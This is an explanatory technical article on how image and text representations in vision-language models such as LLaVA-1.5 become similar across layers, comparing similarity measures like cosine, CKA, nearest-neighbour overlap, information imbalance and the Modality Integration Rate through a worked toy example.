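# Where image and text representations become similar across the layers of vision-language models

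## How images and words pass through the same layers

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and produces text as output. Most of it is a language model, a network that predicts the next piece of text from the pieces before it. In the most common design, the language model receives both the image and the words as a sequence of vectors (lists of a few thousand numbers each) and processes them together in one stack of layers. Somewhere in that stack, the vectors that come from a picture of a dog may start to resemble the vectors that come from the word "dog". Researchers have placed that point at the first layer, in the middle of the stack, and near its end. Their results differ partly because they studied different models and partly because they compared different vectors. The easiest way to see how the choice of vectors affects the result is to follow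 one picture through one model.

### From a photograph to a prediction

This research often uses LLaVA-1.5, an openly available model from 2023. Suppose a user gives it a photograph of a dog and asks, "What animal is this?" According to Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, the model first crops the photograph to a square, resizes it and divides it into 576 patches. A vision encoder, a network that turns pictures into vectors, then produces one vector per patch. The encoder comes from CLIP, an OpenAI model that learnt to match images with captions; *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) reports that the encoder has 24 layers. Every patch can exchange information with every other inside the encoder, so the vector for a patch of the dog's ear already contains some information about the rest of the animal.

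A small trained network, the connector, maps the vision encoder's vectors into the language model's input space, which has a different number of dimensions. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), which introduced LLaVA, uses a single matrix as the connector: $H_v = W \cdot Z_v$, where $Z_v$ holds the encoder's vectors and $H_v$ the vectors that enter the language model. Their follow-up paper, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), replaces the matrix with a two-layer network in LLaVA-1.5. Both connectors produce one vector per image patch. A model that joins a pretrained vision encoder to a pretrained language model through a connector is called an adapter-based model.

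A tokeniser cuts the question into words and fragments of words, and the model looks up a fixed vector for each piece in a table called the embedding matrix. The word "dog" therefore always starts from the same vector, whereas no such table exists for pictures of dogs. The model then joins the image vectors and text vectors into one sequence, with the image first. From here on, an image token is a position in this sequence that comes from an image patch, and a text token is one that comes from a piece of text.

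The language model in the 7-billion-parameter version has 32 layers, and each does two things. Its attention block lets a position gather information from other positions, in proportion to weights that the model computes afresh for every input. Its feed-forward block works on each position separately. The layer adds both results to the vector that was already there:

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

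Here $h_i^{l}$ is the hidden state, the vector that the model holds for position $i$ after layer $l$; $a$ is the contribution of attention and $f$ is that of the feed-forward block. *Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) compares six models in which every hidden state has 4,096 numbers, whether it belongs to a patch of fur or to a question mark. Having the same number of entries makes it possible to compare these vectors, but they may have nothing else in common.

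After the last layer, the model multiplies the last token's hidden state by an output matrix, which gives a score for every entry in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities. "Dog" should come out near the top. This step doesn't use the image tokens' final hidden states. The usual training objective, written out in *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), counts only errors in predicting the words of the target text, so any resemblance between the dog's image tokens and the word "dog" is a by-product of training.

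Two other designs handle the image differently. Native multimodal models learn image tokens and language representations together in one network, and some have no separate vision encoder. Zhu and Wu's examples are SOLO, EVE and SAIL. The other design keeps the image out of the sequence, which holds only text. Suharitdamrong, Alex and colleagues (2026) trained such models alongside adapter-based ones in *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM*. At every layer, or every few layers, a dedicated connector supplies image features for the text tokens to draw on. These features never attend to one another, and each layer receives a fresh projection of the encoder's output rather than features processed by earlier layers. Some models mix designs. Qwen3-VL-8B, according to *Believing Is Seeing* (2026), keeps image tokens in the sequence and adds further vision features at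 their positions after each of the first three layers. The profiles of similarity across layers differ between these designs, and most of the evidence concerns adapter-based models.

### A gap and a bridge

Two papers from 2022 shaped what researchers expected to find. One showed that image and text vectors remain separate even in a model designed to bring them together. The other showed that image representations need little conversion before a language model can use them.

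CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Training raises the cosine similarity of matching image-text pairs (the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way) and lowers that of mismatched pairs. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that, despite this training, CLIP's image vectors and text vectors occupy completely separate regions. Each vector has length 1, and across 5,000 captioned photographs the average image vector was 0.82 from the average text vector. The paper calls this distance the modality gap.

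They trace the gap to the networks' state before training. A deep network with random weights squeezes its outputs into a narrow cone. Pairs of outputs from an untrained ResNet, a standard image network, had an average cosine similarity of 0.99, and the squeezing persisted when they fed networks pure noise. Two encoders with different random weights produce two different cones, so the gap exists from the start, even if both encoders process the same data in the same modality. CLIP's training objective then preserves it. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Yi, Douady and Chen, 2025) lists rival explanations, in which the gap comes from the objective itself, too little training, or information bias in the training data. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) still describes the gap as pronounced in many CLIP-style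 models.

The two-cone explanation does not apply directly to a vision-language model, where image and text tokens pass through the same weights, but two practical lessons carry over. First, Liang and colleagues found average cosine similarities of about 0.5 between the outputs of trained encoders for different inputs, so a score of 0.5 between a dog photograph and the word "dog" may mean nothing without the same photograph's score for "teapot" as a comparison. Second, matching image-text pairs can be closer than mismatched ones even when all of them are far apart, which is how CLIP picks the right caption despite the gap.

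In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) connected an image encoder to GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter language model trained on text alone. They froze both networks and trained only a single linear layer between them, on a captioning task. A linear map can rotate and stretch a space but cannot reorganise it, so the captions should have been useless if the two networks had arranged their concepts in unrelated ways. With CLIP as the encoder, the system scored 54.9 on CIDEr-D, a measure of agreement with human captions that favours informative words. A comparison system that also tuned the encoder and the language model scored 47.5, and one with a frozen encoder with random weights scored 4.8.

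CLIP had learnt from captions, which may have already given its vectors a linguistic structure. Merullo and colleagues therefore repeated the test with BEIT, an encoder that had learnt only from images, by filling in masked parts of them. Its caption score was 22.3. Shown photographs of animals, the language model named the right animal in 59% of captions with CLIP and in 13% with BEIT. Yet when it named the wrong animal, its answer was about as close to the right one in a standard taxonomy with BEIT as with CLIP. On questions about images, with four worked examples in the prompt, BEIT reached 31.7%, below the 37.0% of a language model given no image. A linear map from a purely visual encoder thus carries coarse properties (furry, lives in water) much better than names. After further training on labelled images, BEIT's caption score rose to 51.0, which suggests that the difference comes from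 linguistic supervision rather than network architecture.

None of this shows at which layer image and text representations become similar. A frozen language model can evidently use image vectors, but those vectors might not resemble any word vector when they enter it. Neo and colleagues start from the observation that decoding the connector's output through the vocabulary gives no readable meaning.

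### What attention lets through

Language models of this kind use a causal mask. Before attention converts its scores into weights, the model adds minus infinity to the score between position $i$ and position $j$ if $j$ comes after $i$, and 0 otherwise. Later positions therefore get a weight of zero, so information flows only forwards along the sequence.

When the photograph comes before the question, the 576 image tokens cannot attend to the question at any of the 32 layers. Their hidden states are therefore the same whether the user asks about the animal or the sofa behind it. The question's tokens can attend to every image token at every layer, so by the middle of the stack the hidden state at the word "animal" may hold a good deal of information from the image about a dog.

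Finding that text tokens resemble the image is different from finding that image tokens resemble text. Text tokens can come to resemble the image through copying, as attention moves image content into the text positions. Copying cannot explain why image tokens resemble text that comes after the image or that the model processes in a separate run, because the image tokens never had access to that text. The connector and the layers must have moved them close to the text vectors.

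Under a causal mask, image tokens can attend to text only if it comes before the image, so the order of the prompt determines which words can influence them. In some tests, *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) placed the question "What is in the image?" before the image, which let the image tokens attend to it. Even when the question comes last, a system message or a label for the user's turn may come before the image. Zhu and Wu found that in five models the image tokens gave a larger share of their attention to text than the text tokens gave to the image.

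### Four comparisons

Studies of convergence differ first of all in which two sets of vectors they compare.

Zhu and Wu gave the model each image-text pair as one sequence. They averaged the hidden states of the image tokens and those of the text tokens separately, then measured at every layer how similar the two sets of averages were across pairs. Suharitdamrong and colleagues also worked within one sequence, projecting image and text hidden states into three dimensions and checking whether the two clouds merge. This comparison describes the model in ordinary use, but tokens of one modality can copy information from the other, which may raise their similarity. Zhu and Wu point out that a rising score also doesn't show which modality changed, so they tracked each modality against its own starting state as well.

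Wu and colleagues avoided the leak by running the image and its caption through the model separately. They took 1,000 captioned photographs, measured the cosine similarity between the hidden states of each image and its caption, and subtracted the average for mismatched pairs at the same layer. No attention connects the two runs, so any remaining similarity comes from the weights. The method's weakness is that a caption is only loosely equivalent to a picture, since "a dog on a sofa" leaves out details such as the lamp, the carpet and the dog's breed.

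A third approach compares the last token of two prompts instead of the image or caption tokens. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (Palacios, Basile and colleagues, 2026) compares that token's hidden states when a model receives an image and a question, and when it receives a caption of the image and the same question. The model answers from this token, so the comparison bears closely on behaviour. But it is the same text token in both prompts, with the same input vector, and its hidden state can differ between images only after attention has brought in information from the image or caption. The comparison therefore reveals little about whether image tokens resemble words in low layers. In high layers, two prompts with the same answer may have similar hidden states simply because the model is about to produce the same word.

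The remaining method compares each image token with a set of text vectors and finds the nearest match. Neo and colleagues used the model's output matrix as the set, a technique called the logit lens. Krojer and colleagues built theirs from the hidden states of words in about three million captions, taken at several depths. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025), Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, dictionaries that rewrite a hidden state as a handful of active features, to test how well the language model's features describe image tokens. All three studies test whether image tokens resemble text, but the answer depends heavily on the set used. The output matrix is applied at the end of the network, so image tokens in early layers could resemble text vectors from those layers without resembling anything in the matrix.

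### Three stages, or alignment from the start

The usual account divides the model's layers into three groups. Early layers process images and text differently, middle layers represent meaning in a form both share, and late layers turn that representation into output. The best-known version is Wu and colleagues' semantic hub hypothesis, named after a neuroscience theory in which one brain region integrates information from separate sensory areas. They propose that Chinese sentences, code and audio also pass through the shared middle layers. Their condition for a hub is relative. The representation of a dog photograph must be closer to that of "a dog on a sofa" than to that of an unrelated caption, but it need not be close in absolute terms. Palacios and colleagues describe the same three regions in vision-language models. Venhoff and colleagues likewise found that image tokens fit the language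 model's features better in middle-to-late layers than in early ones, in a model whose encoder and language model both stayed frozen.

Because models differ in size, studies often give a layer's position as normalised depth, the layer number divided by the total number of layers. In LLaVA-1.5, which has 32 layers, layer 16 has a normalised depth of 0.5.

A rival view is that images and text align from the first layer. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) took the vector for a word at a chosen layer of Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model from Google. They adjusted the pixels of a grey square until the image had a similar vector at that layer, then asked a different model what the image showed. For several kinds of concept, including animals and seasons, that model often recognised the target in images made from layer 1 when it was given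 the category. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) also reports that visual tokens partly align with the language model's input embeddings, contrary to what it calls the common belief that alignment emerges in the middle to late layers.

The two views conflict less than their wording suggests. Wybitul and colleagues show that some alignment exists early, though their method can only set a lower bound on it, since an image may fail because the search failed, not because alignment is absent. Palacios and colleagues locate the layers where alignment is greatest. Both could be true of a model in which a faint correspondence at layer 1 grows towards the middle layers. They would be incompatible if one claimed that early layers keep image and text in unrelated forms, or if the other claimed that the middle layers add nothing to a correspondence the connector has already established.

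## Ways to measure similarity at each layer

Every similarity measure discards some information before it compares images with text. A measure may ignore the average difference between the modalities, the directions in which concepts lie, or which caption belongs to which photograph. Two studies of the same hidden states can therefore find convergence at different layers if they use different measures.

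Suppose, as a toy example, that each vector has four coordinates. The first two encode the concept, so "dog" is (1, 0), "teapot" is (0, 1) and "sofa" is (−1, −1). The last two encode the modality. The third is 5 in every image vector, and the fourth is 5 in every text vector.

| Concept | Image vector | Text vector |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (1, 0, 5, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 5) |
| Teapot | (0, 1, 5, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 5) |
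| Sofa | (−1, −1, 5, 0) | (−1, −1, 0, 5) |

The image and text vectors for a concept are identical in their concept coordinates and have nothing in common in their modality coordinates. Real hidden states have thousands of coordinates, which don't separate neatly into these two groups.

### Cosine similarity and its corrections

The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. A photograph yields hundreds of vectors and its caption perhaps a dozen, so a study has to reduce many possible cosines to one score. The simplest way is to average the tokens of each modality first. Shukor and Cord (2024), in *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, studied language models that receive images, video and audio through a connector. They define the score at layer $l$ as

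$$\mathrm{SimAvg}^l=\cos\left(\bar p^{\,l},\ \bar t^{\,l}\right),\qquad \bar p^{\,l}=\frac{1}{N_p}\sum_i p_i^l,\qquad \bar t^{\,l}=\frac{1}{N_t}\sum_j t_j^l$$

where $p_i^l$ are the $N_p$ image tokens and $t_j^l$ the $N_t$ text tokens. With one token per item, as in the toy example, the dog photograph and the word "dog" score 1/26, or about 0.04. The dog photograph and the teapot photograph score 25/26, or about 0.96. Someone who saw only these numbers might conclude that the vectors record modality and almost nothing else. Yet the concept coordinates match exactly. The raw cosine barely registers the match because the 5s make up 25/26 of each vector's squared length.

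Averaging also hides a small object in a large scene. Best-match cosine avoids this by keeping only the most similar pair of tokens:

$$\mathrm{MaxSim}^l=\max_{i,j}\ \cos(p_i^l,t_j^l)$$

The maximum cosine similarity between any image token and any text token can be high even if only a small part of the image, such as a dog in one corner, matches the text. It also tends to be high by chance, because 576 image tokens and 20 text tokens form 11,520 pairs. Shukor and Cord also tried the minimum, the mean and the median. In the models they trained on a single task each, the minimum and the mean did not show the rise in similarity that the other measures did. They infer that not all image tokens align with text, or should.

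Centring removes the part that all vectors of a modality share. If $\mu_P^l$ and $\mu_T^l$ are the average image vector and the average text vector at layer $l$, the centred cosine is

$$\cos\left(p^l-\mu_P^l,\ t^l-\mu_T^l\right)$$

In the example, the averages are (0, 0, 5, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 5). Subtracting them leaves only the concept coordinates, and all three matching pairs score 1. The result depends on the examples used to compute the averages. If every photograph shows an animal, centring also removes whatever the animals have in common. Centred vectors also add up to zero, which pushes the scores of mismatched pairs towards negative values when the sample is small. Their average is −0.47 in the example, but the effect would be negligible with a thousand pairs.

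Baseline-subtracted similarity keeps the raw vectors and corrects the score instead:

$$B^l=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \cos(p_i^l,t_i^l)-\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(p_i^l,t_j^l)$$

The first term is the average similarity for matching pairs, and the second is the average for mismatched pairs. Wu and colleagues subtract the second from the first because absolute similarities are hard to interpret in high-dimensional spaces. In their experiment with 5,260 English sentences and their Chinese translations, the raw cosine similarity between translations was high, but they needed the subtraction to see that the gap between translations and unrelated sentences was largest in the middle layers.

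In the toy example, matching pairs average 0.05 and mismatched pairs −0.03, so the score is 0.08, which is correctly positive but small for a perfect match. If a later layer shrinks the 5s to 1s and leaves the concept coordinates unchanged, the score rises to 0.83, although the concepts match no better. A peak in baseline-subtracted similarity can therefore mean either that the concepts match better or that the modality offset has shrunk relative to the concept content. The centred cosine is 1 in both layers, so reporting it alongside the baseline-subtracted score would help distinguish these two explanations.

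All these measures depend on direction. Rotating the images' concept coordinates by 90 degrees moves the dog to (0, 1), the teapot to (−1, 0) and the sofa to (1, −1), and the centred cosine of every matching pair falls from 1 to 0. A best-match search is then misleading because it pairs every image with the wrong word. The dog's image vector now has a centred cosine of 1 with the word "teapot", the teapot's nearest word is "sofa" and the sofa's is "dog". A study that recorded the best match's score without checking the word would report excellent alignment.

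### Comparing patterns of distance

Another family of measures tests whether photographs that lie close together have captions that also lie close together, without comparing image vectors directly with text vectors. An offset or rotation between the modalities does not affect these measures, because neither changes the distances within each modality.

Nearest-neighbour overlap is the most direct version. For each item $i$, it takes the $k$ nearest items among the images and the $k$ nearest among the texts, then counts how many appear in both lists:

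$$O_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{\left|\mathcal N_k^{\mathrm{img}}(i)\cap \mathcal N_k^{\mathrm{text}}(i)\right|}{k}$$

In the example, the dog and the teapot are each other's nearest neighbours in both modalities. The sofa is equally far from both, and if the tie is broken the same way in both modalities, the overlap for $k=1$ is 1. This is less impressive than it sounds, because unrelated sets of three items have an expected overlap of one half. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the expected overlap for unrelated sets of $N$ items is $k/(N-1)$, which is about 1% in the paper's experiments with 1,024 items and $k=10$.

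The overlap ignores the distances to the neighbours and everything beyond the $k$ nearest. A single outlier can also make it fail. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) describes how such a point can enter the neighbour lists of a vast number of items and displace their true neighbours.

Linear CKA (centred kernel alignment) uses the whole pattern at once. Put the centred image vectors into the rows of a matrix $X$ and the centred text vectors into the rows of $Y$, in the same order. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, define

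$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. There is a more intuitive way to read the formula, which *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) spells out. Make a table of the dot products between every pair of centred images, and another for the texts. CKA is the cosine between the two tables. In the toy example both tables are

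$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1\\0&1&-1\\-1&-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

so CKA is 1. The rotation does not alter a single entry, and CKA stays at 1 while the centred matching cosine drops to 0. Exchanging the text vectors for "dog" and "teapot" also leaves CKA at 1, because the three concepts form a symmetrical triangle.

CKA is unaffected by uniform scaling, as well as by offset and rotation, but it changes when one axis stretches more than another. If the images' first concept coordinate is multiplied by ten, CKA falls to 0.80, although the dog and the teapot remain each other's nearest neighbours. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows more generally that two sets can share the order of all their distances, and so pass a neighbour test, but still fail a CKA test.

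Kornblith and colleagues chose this sensitivity deliberately. They prove that a measure which ignores every invertible linear transformation cannot distinguish between representations that have at least as many dimensions as there are examples. They also argue that the large components carry meaning, since networks trained from different random starting points develop similar ones. Other work treats the same property as a weakness. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) shows that CKA gives much more weight to high-variance components than a closely related measure does, because CKA squares the singular values that the other measure adds up. Two sets of representations can score close to 1 if they agree on one very large component and little else. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) reports an experiment in which CKA remained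 high even after removing components had cut a model's accuracy by more than 15 percent. It also describes the opposite failure, in which moving a single example in one of two identical representations brought CKA almost to zero.

Small samples inflate CKA. When vectors have many more dimensions than there are examples, random vectors are nearly perpendicular. Both tables of dot products have large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, so they look alike even if the data are unrelated. For $N$ examples of independent random vectors with equal variance in all $d$ dimensions, the expected score is roughly $d/(N+d)$. This gives about 0.89 for eight dimensions per example, the highest ratio among the trained image and language models that Gröger and colleagues compared.

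The same formula gives 0.29 for the 10,000 image-text pairs and 4,096 dimensions that Zhu and Wu used. The true chance level is probably lower, since real hidden states concentrate their variance in fewer dimensions. Zhu and Wu also found that the number of dimensions needed to capture most of the variance changes with depth, so the chance level should differ between layers.

The remedy is to break the pairing and see what score remains. Gröger and colleagues shuffle the texts many times, recompute the similarity each time, and take a high percentile $\tau$ of the results as the new zero:

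$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s_{\mathrm{obs}}-\tau}{s_{\max}-\tau},\,0\right)$$

Here $s_{\mathrm{obs}}$ is the observed score and $s_{\max}$ is the highest possible score. They applied this correction to 204 pairs of separately trained vision and language models to check an earlier finding that image and text representations become more alike as models improve. The correction lowered linear CKA's correlation with the language models' performance from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The better models' representations were more alike in which items were neighbours, but there was little evidence that they were more alike in overall geometry. These were separate networks, so the result is not direct evidence about layers that process both modalities, but the same bias can arise there.

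"CKA" can also refer to different calculations, which give different values on the same data. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) compares variants that differ in how they compute similarities between examples, estimate dependence and convert the result into a score.

### Information imbalance

Unlike overlap and CKA, which are symmetric, information imbalance can show that one set of vectors contains information the other lacks. Glielmo, Zeni and colleagues (2021) developed it in *Ranking the information content of distance measures* to find the most informative variables in a dataset. Palacios and colleagues apply it to prompts that contain either an image or its caption.

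The calculation starts with an item $i$ among the image prompts. Find its nearest neighbour $n_i$ there, then look up how near that same neighbour is among the caption prompts. A rank of 1 means that it is the nearest there too. Adding up the ranks gives

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{img}\to\mathrm{text}}=\frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i} r^{\mathrm{text}}_{i,\,n_i}$$

Unlike the other scores, a low imbalance means strong agreement. If the two sets are unrelated, the neighbour's rank can be anything from 1 to $N-1$, with an average of $N/2$, and the imbalance is about 1. If every nearest neighbour in one set is also nearest in the other, each rank is 1 and the imbalance is $2/N$. The lowest possible value is 0.67 for three concepts, which the toy example reaches both before and after the rotation, and 0.0007 for 3,000 prompts, which is effectively 0.

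Swapping the two modalities gives $\Delta_{\mathrm{text}\to\mathrm{img}}$, which may be quite different. Glielmo and colleagues illustrate this with points along a noisy curve, where a point's height determines its horizontal position but not the other way round. For one point, the nearest neighbour by height was the seventh nearest horizontally, while the nearest neighbour horizontally was the thirty-fifth nearest by height. Height predicts horizontal position better than the reverse, so the imbalance from height to horizontal position is lower. If both imbalances are low, the sets carry equivalent information, and if both are near 1, they are unrelated. If one is low and the other is high, one set contains the information in the other.

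The asymmetry can be large in real networks. Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, compared vision models using 10,000 images. Predicting a late layer of DINOv2, a model trained without labels, from an early layer of iGPT, which learnt to predict the next pixel, gave an imbalance of 0.92. Predicting iGPT's layers from a late layer of DINOv2 gave 0.6 or lower. They prefer the measure to CKA partly because it shows this asymmetry, and partly because distances between far-apart points are unreliable in high-dimensional spaces.

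Relying on the single nearest neighbour also makes the measure sensitive to near-duplicates in a dataset, which will be neighbours in almost any representation and will lower the imbalance without revealing much. The prompts in the study by Palacios and colleagues raise a similar concern, because the image and caption versions contain the same question. Two prompts that both include "What colour is the car?" may be neighbours in both sets because of the question alone. Palacios and colleagues compare the same prompts before and after training, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

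### Comparing clouds without pairs

A distributional distance can be computed without knowing which caption belongs to which image. All the measures so far require that pairing, except an unchecked best match. A distributional distance treats all image tokens as one cloud and all text tokens as another, and measures how much the clouds differ in position and shape.

The best-known example for vision-language models is the Modality Integration Rate, or MIR, from Huang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering Cross-Modal Alignment in Large Vision-Language Models with Modality Integration Rate*. The calculation has four steps:

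1. At each layer $k$, multiply all image and text tokens by the same factor $\alpha_k$, chosen so that the text tokens have an average length of 1.
2. Remove tokens with unusually large lengths, using a cut-off of three standard deviations.
3. Compute the Fréchet distance between the remaining clouds, from their means $\mu$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma$.
4. Add up the distances over all layers and take the logarithm.

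$$\mathrm{MIR}=\log\sum_k F_k,\qquad F_k=\|\mu_v-\mu_t\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_v+\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_t-2\,\mathrm{Tr}\sqrt{\Sigma_v\Sigma_t}$$

Here $F_k$ is the Fréchet distance at layer $k$, and the subscripts $v$ and $t$ stand for vision and text. The first term of $F_k$ measures the distance between the centres of the clouds, and the other three together measure how much the clouds differ in spread and orientation. Lower values mean the clouds are more alike.

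The scaling step makes layers comparable, since token vectors tend to grow longer with depth. Huang and colleagues chose not to scale every vector to length 1, because image and text tokens can differ greatly in length, especially in early layers, and they wanted the measure to include that difference. Cosine similarity does not depend on length. Doubling the length of every image vector in the toy example leaves all the cosines unchanged but raises the Fréchet distance from 1.90 to 4.82.

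MIR was designed to judge the first stage of a model's training without having to complete the second. Training a model on the same data twice made its training loss drop sharply at the start of the second pass, but didn't change MIR or the model's eventual benchmark scores much, so MIR was a better guide to those scores than the loss. The separate terms of the sum also show how the gap between image and text representations varies across layers. In most of the models examined, it narrowed over the first several layers and closed in the middle ones.

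This profile does not necessarily show that images of dogs approach the word "dog". In one test, Huang and colleagues paired 100 photographs first with their own captions and then with unrelated news text of the same length, and MIR hardly changed. This is useful for monitoring training, since the choice of test data matters little, but it is a serious limitation for locating shared concepts. The image and text clouds can overlap completely even when every image is next to the wrong word.

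### Three different claims

We can now apply all the measures to the toy example. The middle column of results shows the effect of rotating the images' concept coordinates, and the last column shows the effect of shrinking the modality coordinates from 5 to 1.

| Measure | Original vectors | Image concepts rotated | Modality offset reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine, dog pair | 0.04 | 0 | 0.50 |
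| Baseline-subtracted cosine | 0.08 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Centred cosine, dog pair | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, $k=1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Information imbalance (best possible: 0.67) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Fréchet distance after text scaling | 1.90 | 1.92 | 0.87 |

"Separate", "aligned" and "same geometry" are three different claims. Image and text vectors are separate if they occupy different regions, which the Fréchet distance detects. They are aligned if a photograph of a dog differs from the average image in the same direction as "dog" differs from the average text, which the centred cosine tests directly. They have the same geometry if the images relate to one another as the texts do, even if the directions differ. CKA, neighbour overlap and information imbalance measure this.

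The original image and word vectors are separate, have the same geometry and are aligned, so a finding that the modalities are separate does not contradict a finding that they are aligned. The rotation removes the alignment but preserves the separation and the shared geometry. Deleting the 5s as well removes almost all of the separation, but no image matches its own word.

The distinction between alignment and shared geometry matters especially inside a single model. Kornblith and colleagues used CKA to compare different networks, whose coordinates have no common meaning, so the measure had to ignore rotation. In a vision-language model, both modalities pass through the same weights. A feed-forward unit that responds to the direction (1, 0) will respond to the word "dog" and to a picture of a dog whose representation is aligned with the word's, but not to one whose representation is rotated.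 High CKA therefore shows that some simple transformation might bring the modalities together, but not that the next layer can already treat them alike.

### Narrow cones and dominant dimensions

A set of vectors is anisotropic if the vectors lie in a narrow cone, as CLIP's image vectors and text vectors do. The image vectors in the toy example have an average cosine of 0.92 with one another, though they represent three different concepts. Shukor and Cord found that image and text tokens occupy different cones inside language models, which lowers the raw cosine between modalities even when the concepts match.

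The choice of score affects how narrow the cones appear. Shukor and Cord measured a weaker effect with the median over individual tokens than with averaged tokens. This is expected, because averaging cancels the features that distinguish individual tokens and preserves what they share.

A few dimensions with very large values can create a cone on their own. If every vector in the example had a fifth coordinate of 100, regardless of concept or modality, the dog photograph would have a raw cosine of 0.9975 with "dog" and 0.9974 with "teapot". Anyone who looked only at the first number would see near-perfect alignment. Subtracting the baseline would correct this but leave a score that might be too small to see on a plot, whereas centring would remove the constant coordinate.

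Centring cannot fix a large dimension that varies between examples, perhaps with prompt length, and such a dimension can dominate cosines, distances and CKA. One remedy is to divide each centred dimension by its standard deviation so that all dimensions vary equally, but this can amplify dimensions that contain only noise. Krojer and colleagues found no systematic evidence that a few dimensions dominated the cosines in their study. In a November 2026 update, they still rescaled each dimension this way to stop a few text vectors from being the nearest neighbours of most image tokens.

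### Pooling and incomplete captions

Suppose a photograph has two patches, one of a dog and one of a sofa, and its caption says only "dog". After centring, the dog patch is (1, 0) and the sofa patch is (−1, −1), so their average is (0, −0.5). The cosine between this average and "dog" is 0, even though the dog patch matches the word perfectly. If the caption also mentions the sofa, the average of the two words has a cosine of 1 with the average of the patches. Averaging therefore made an incomplete caption look like a failure of alignment.

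Real captions omit much of what an image shows, so perfect similarity is not a sensible target for averaged image tokens. The problem is worse if captions in some datasets omit more than those in others. Palacios and colleagues used human-written captions for two of their datasets and captions generated by another model, Qwen3-VL, for the rest. Incomplete captions can also affect the direction of information imbalance. If photographs are neighbours because of their lighting but their captions don't mention it, the captions cannot preserve those neighbours, even in a model that aligns every named object perfectly.

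A single token with an extremely long vector can also determine the direction of an average. Shukor and Cord found a few such tokens among both the text tokens and the image tokens of their single-task models. In models based on LLaVA-1.5, these tokens appeared mainly in the system message (the fixed text at the start of a prompt), which Shukor and Cord excluded from their analysis. Two studies that both report an "average text vector" may therefore differ because only one included the system message.

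### Comparing only the same layer

Most profiles compare image and text tokens from the same layer, which assumes that the two modalities reach comparable stages of processing at the same depth. But a vision encoder has already processed the image before it reaches the first layer, so early image tokens may best match text tokens from a later layer. Krojer and colleagues found that image tokens at the input were often closest to text from layers 8 to 16. A same-layer comparison would show weak similarity at the start and a rise towards the middle, even if the image tokens hardly changed and most of the change was in the text tokens.

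Comparing every layer with every other avoids assuming which layers correspond. Mahaut and Baroni compared an early, a middle and a late layer of each vision model they studied with all the layers of the others. Layers at similar relative depths usually matched best, but any given layer of another model predicted all of iGPT's layers about equally well.

Comparing every image layer with every text layer in a 32-layer model gives 1,024 scores, and the highest will look good even if the representations are unrelated. When Gröger and colleagues generated random data for two artificial models, the highest CKA between any of their layers increased with the number of layers. Correcting each pair separately did not solve this, so they shuffle the pairing between examples in the same way at all layers, repeat the entire search, and compare the real maximum with the maxima from the shuffled data.

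## Image tokens in the early layers

Image tokens enter the language model far from the text tokens, and most layers change them only a little. Yet Wybitul and colleagues used a word's hidden state at layer 1 to construct a picture that another model recognised as the thing the word names. The two findings are compatible because the first concerns the large offset between image and text representations, while the second concerns the much smaller differences between concepts, such as a dog and a teapot.

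### Separate regions

*Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) compares each image token at the input with every word embedding in the model. For most patches, even the closest word has a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, which means the two vectors are nearly perpendicular. A patch of a dog's fur is therefore unlikely to start out close to "dog".

Shukor and Cord gave an early account of what happens to image tokens after they enter the language model. They froze Vicuna-1.5, the 7-billion-parameter language model in LLaVA-1.5, and trained two kinds of model around it. For the single-task models, they trained a separate connector on each dataset of images, videos or sounds, using encoders that had not been trained on captions. The others were variants of LLaVA-1.5, trained on its usual mixture of tasks. The variant they analysed most, LLaVA-1.5-4, resembles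 the single-task models because it skips the first stage of LLaVA's training and uses a small transformer as its connector.

In both set-ups, the averaged image tokens and averaged text tokens had low cosine similarity, around 0.1 in the single-task models and 0.15 in LLaVA-1.5-4. Averages from the same modality were much more similar to each other, so each modality occupied its own cone in the representation space. A plot of the hidden states at layer 24 of 32 still showed separate groups for image and text. Training the language model too, as the standard LLaVA-1.5 does, raised the similarity between modalities but did not change the overall pattern.

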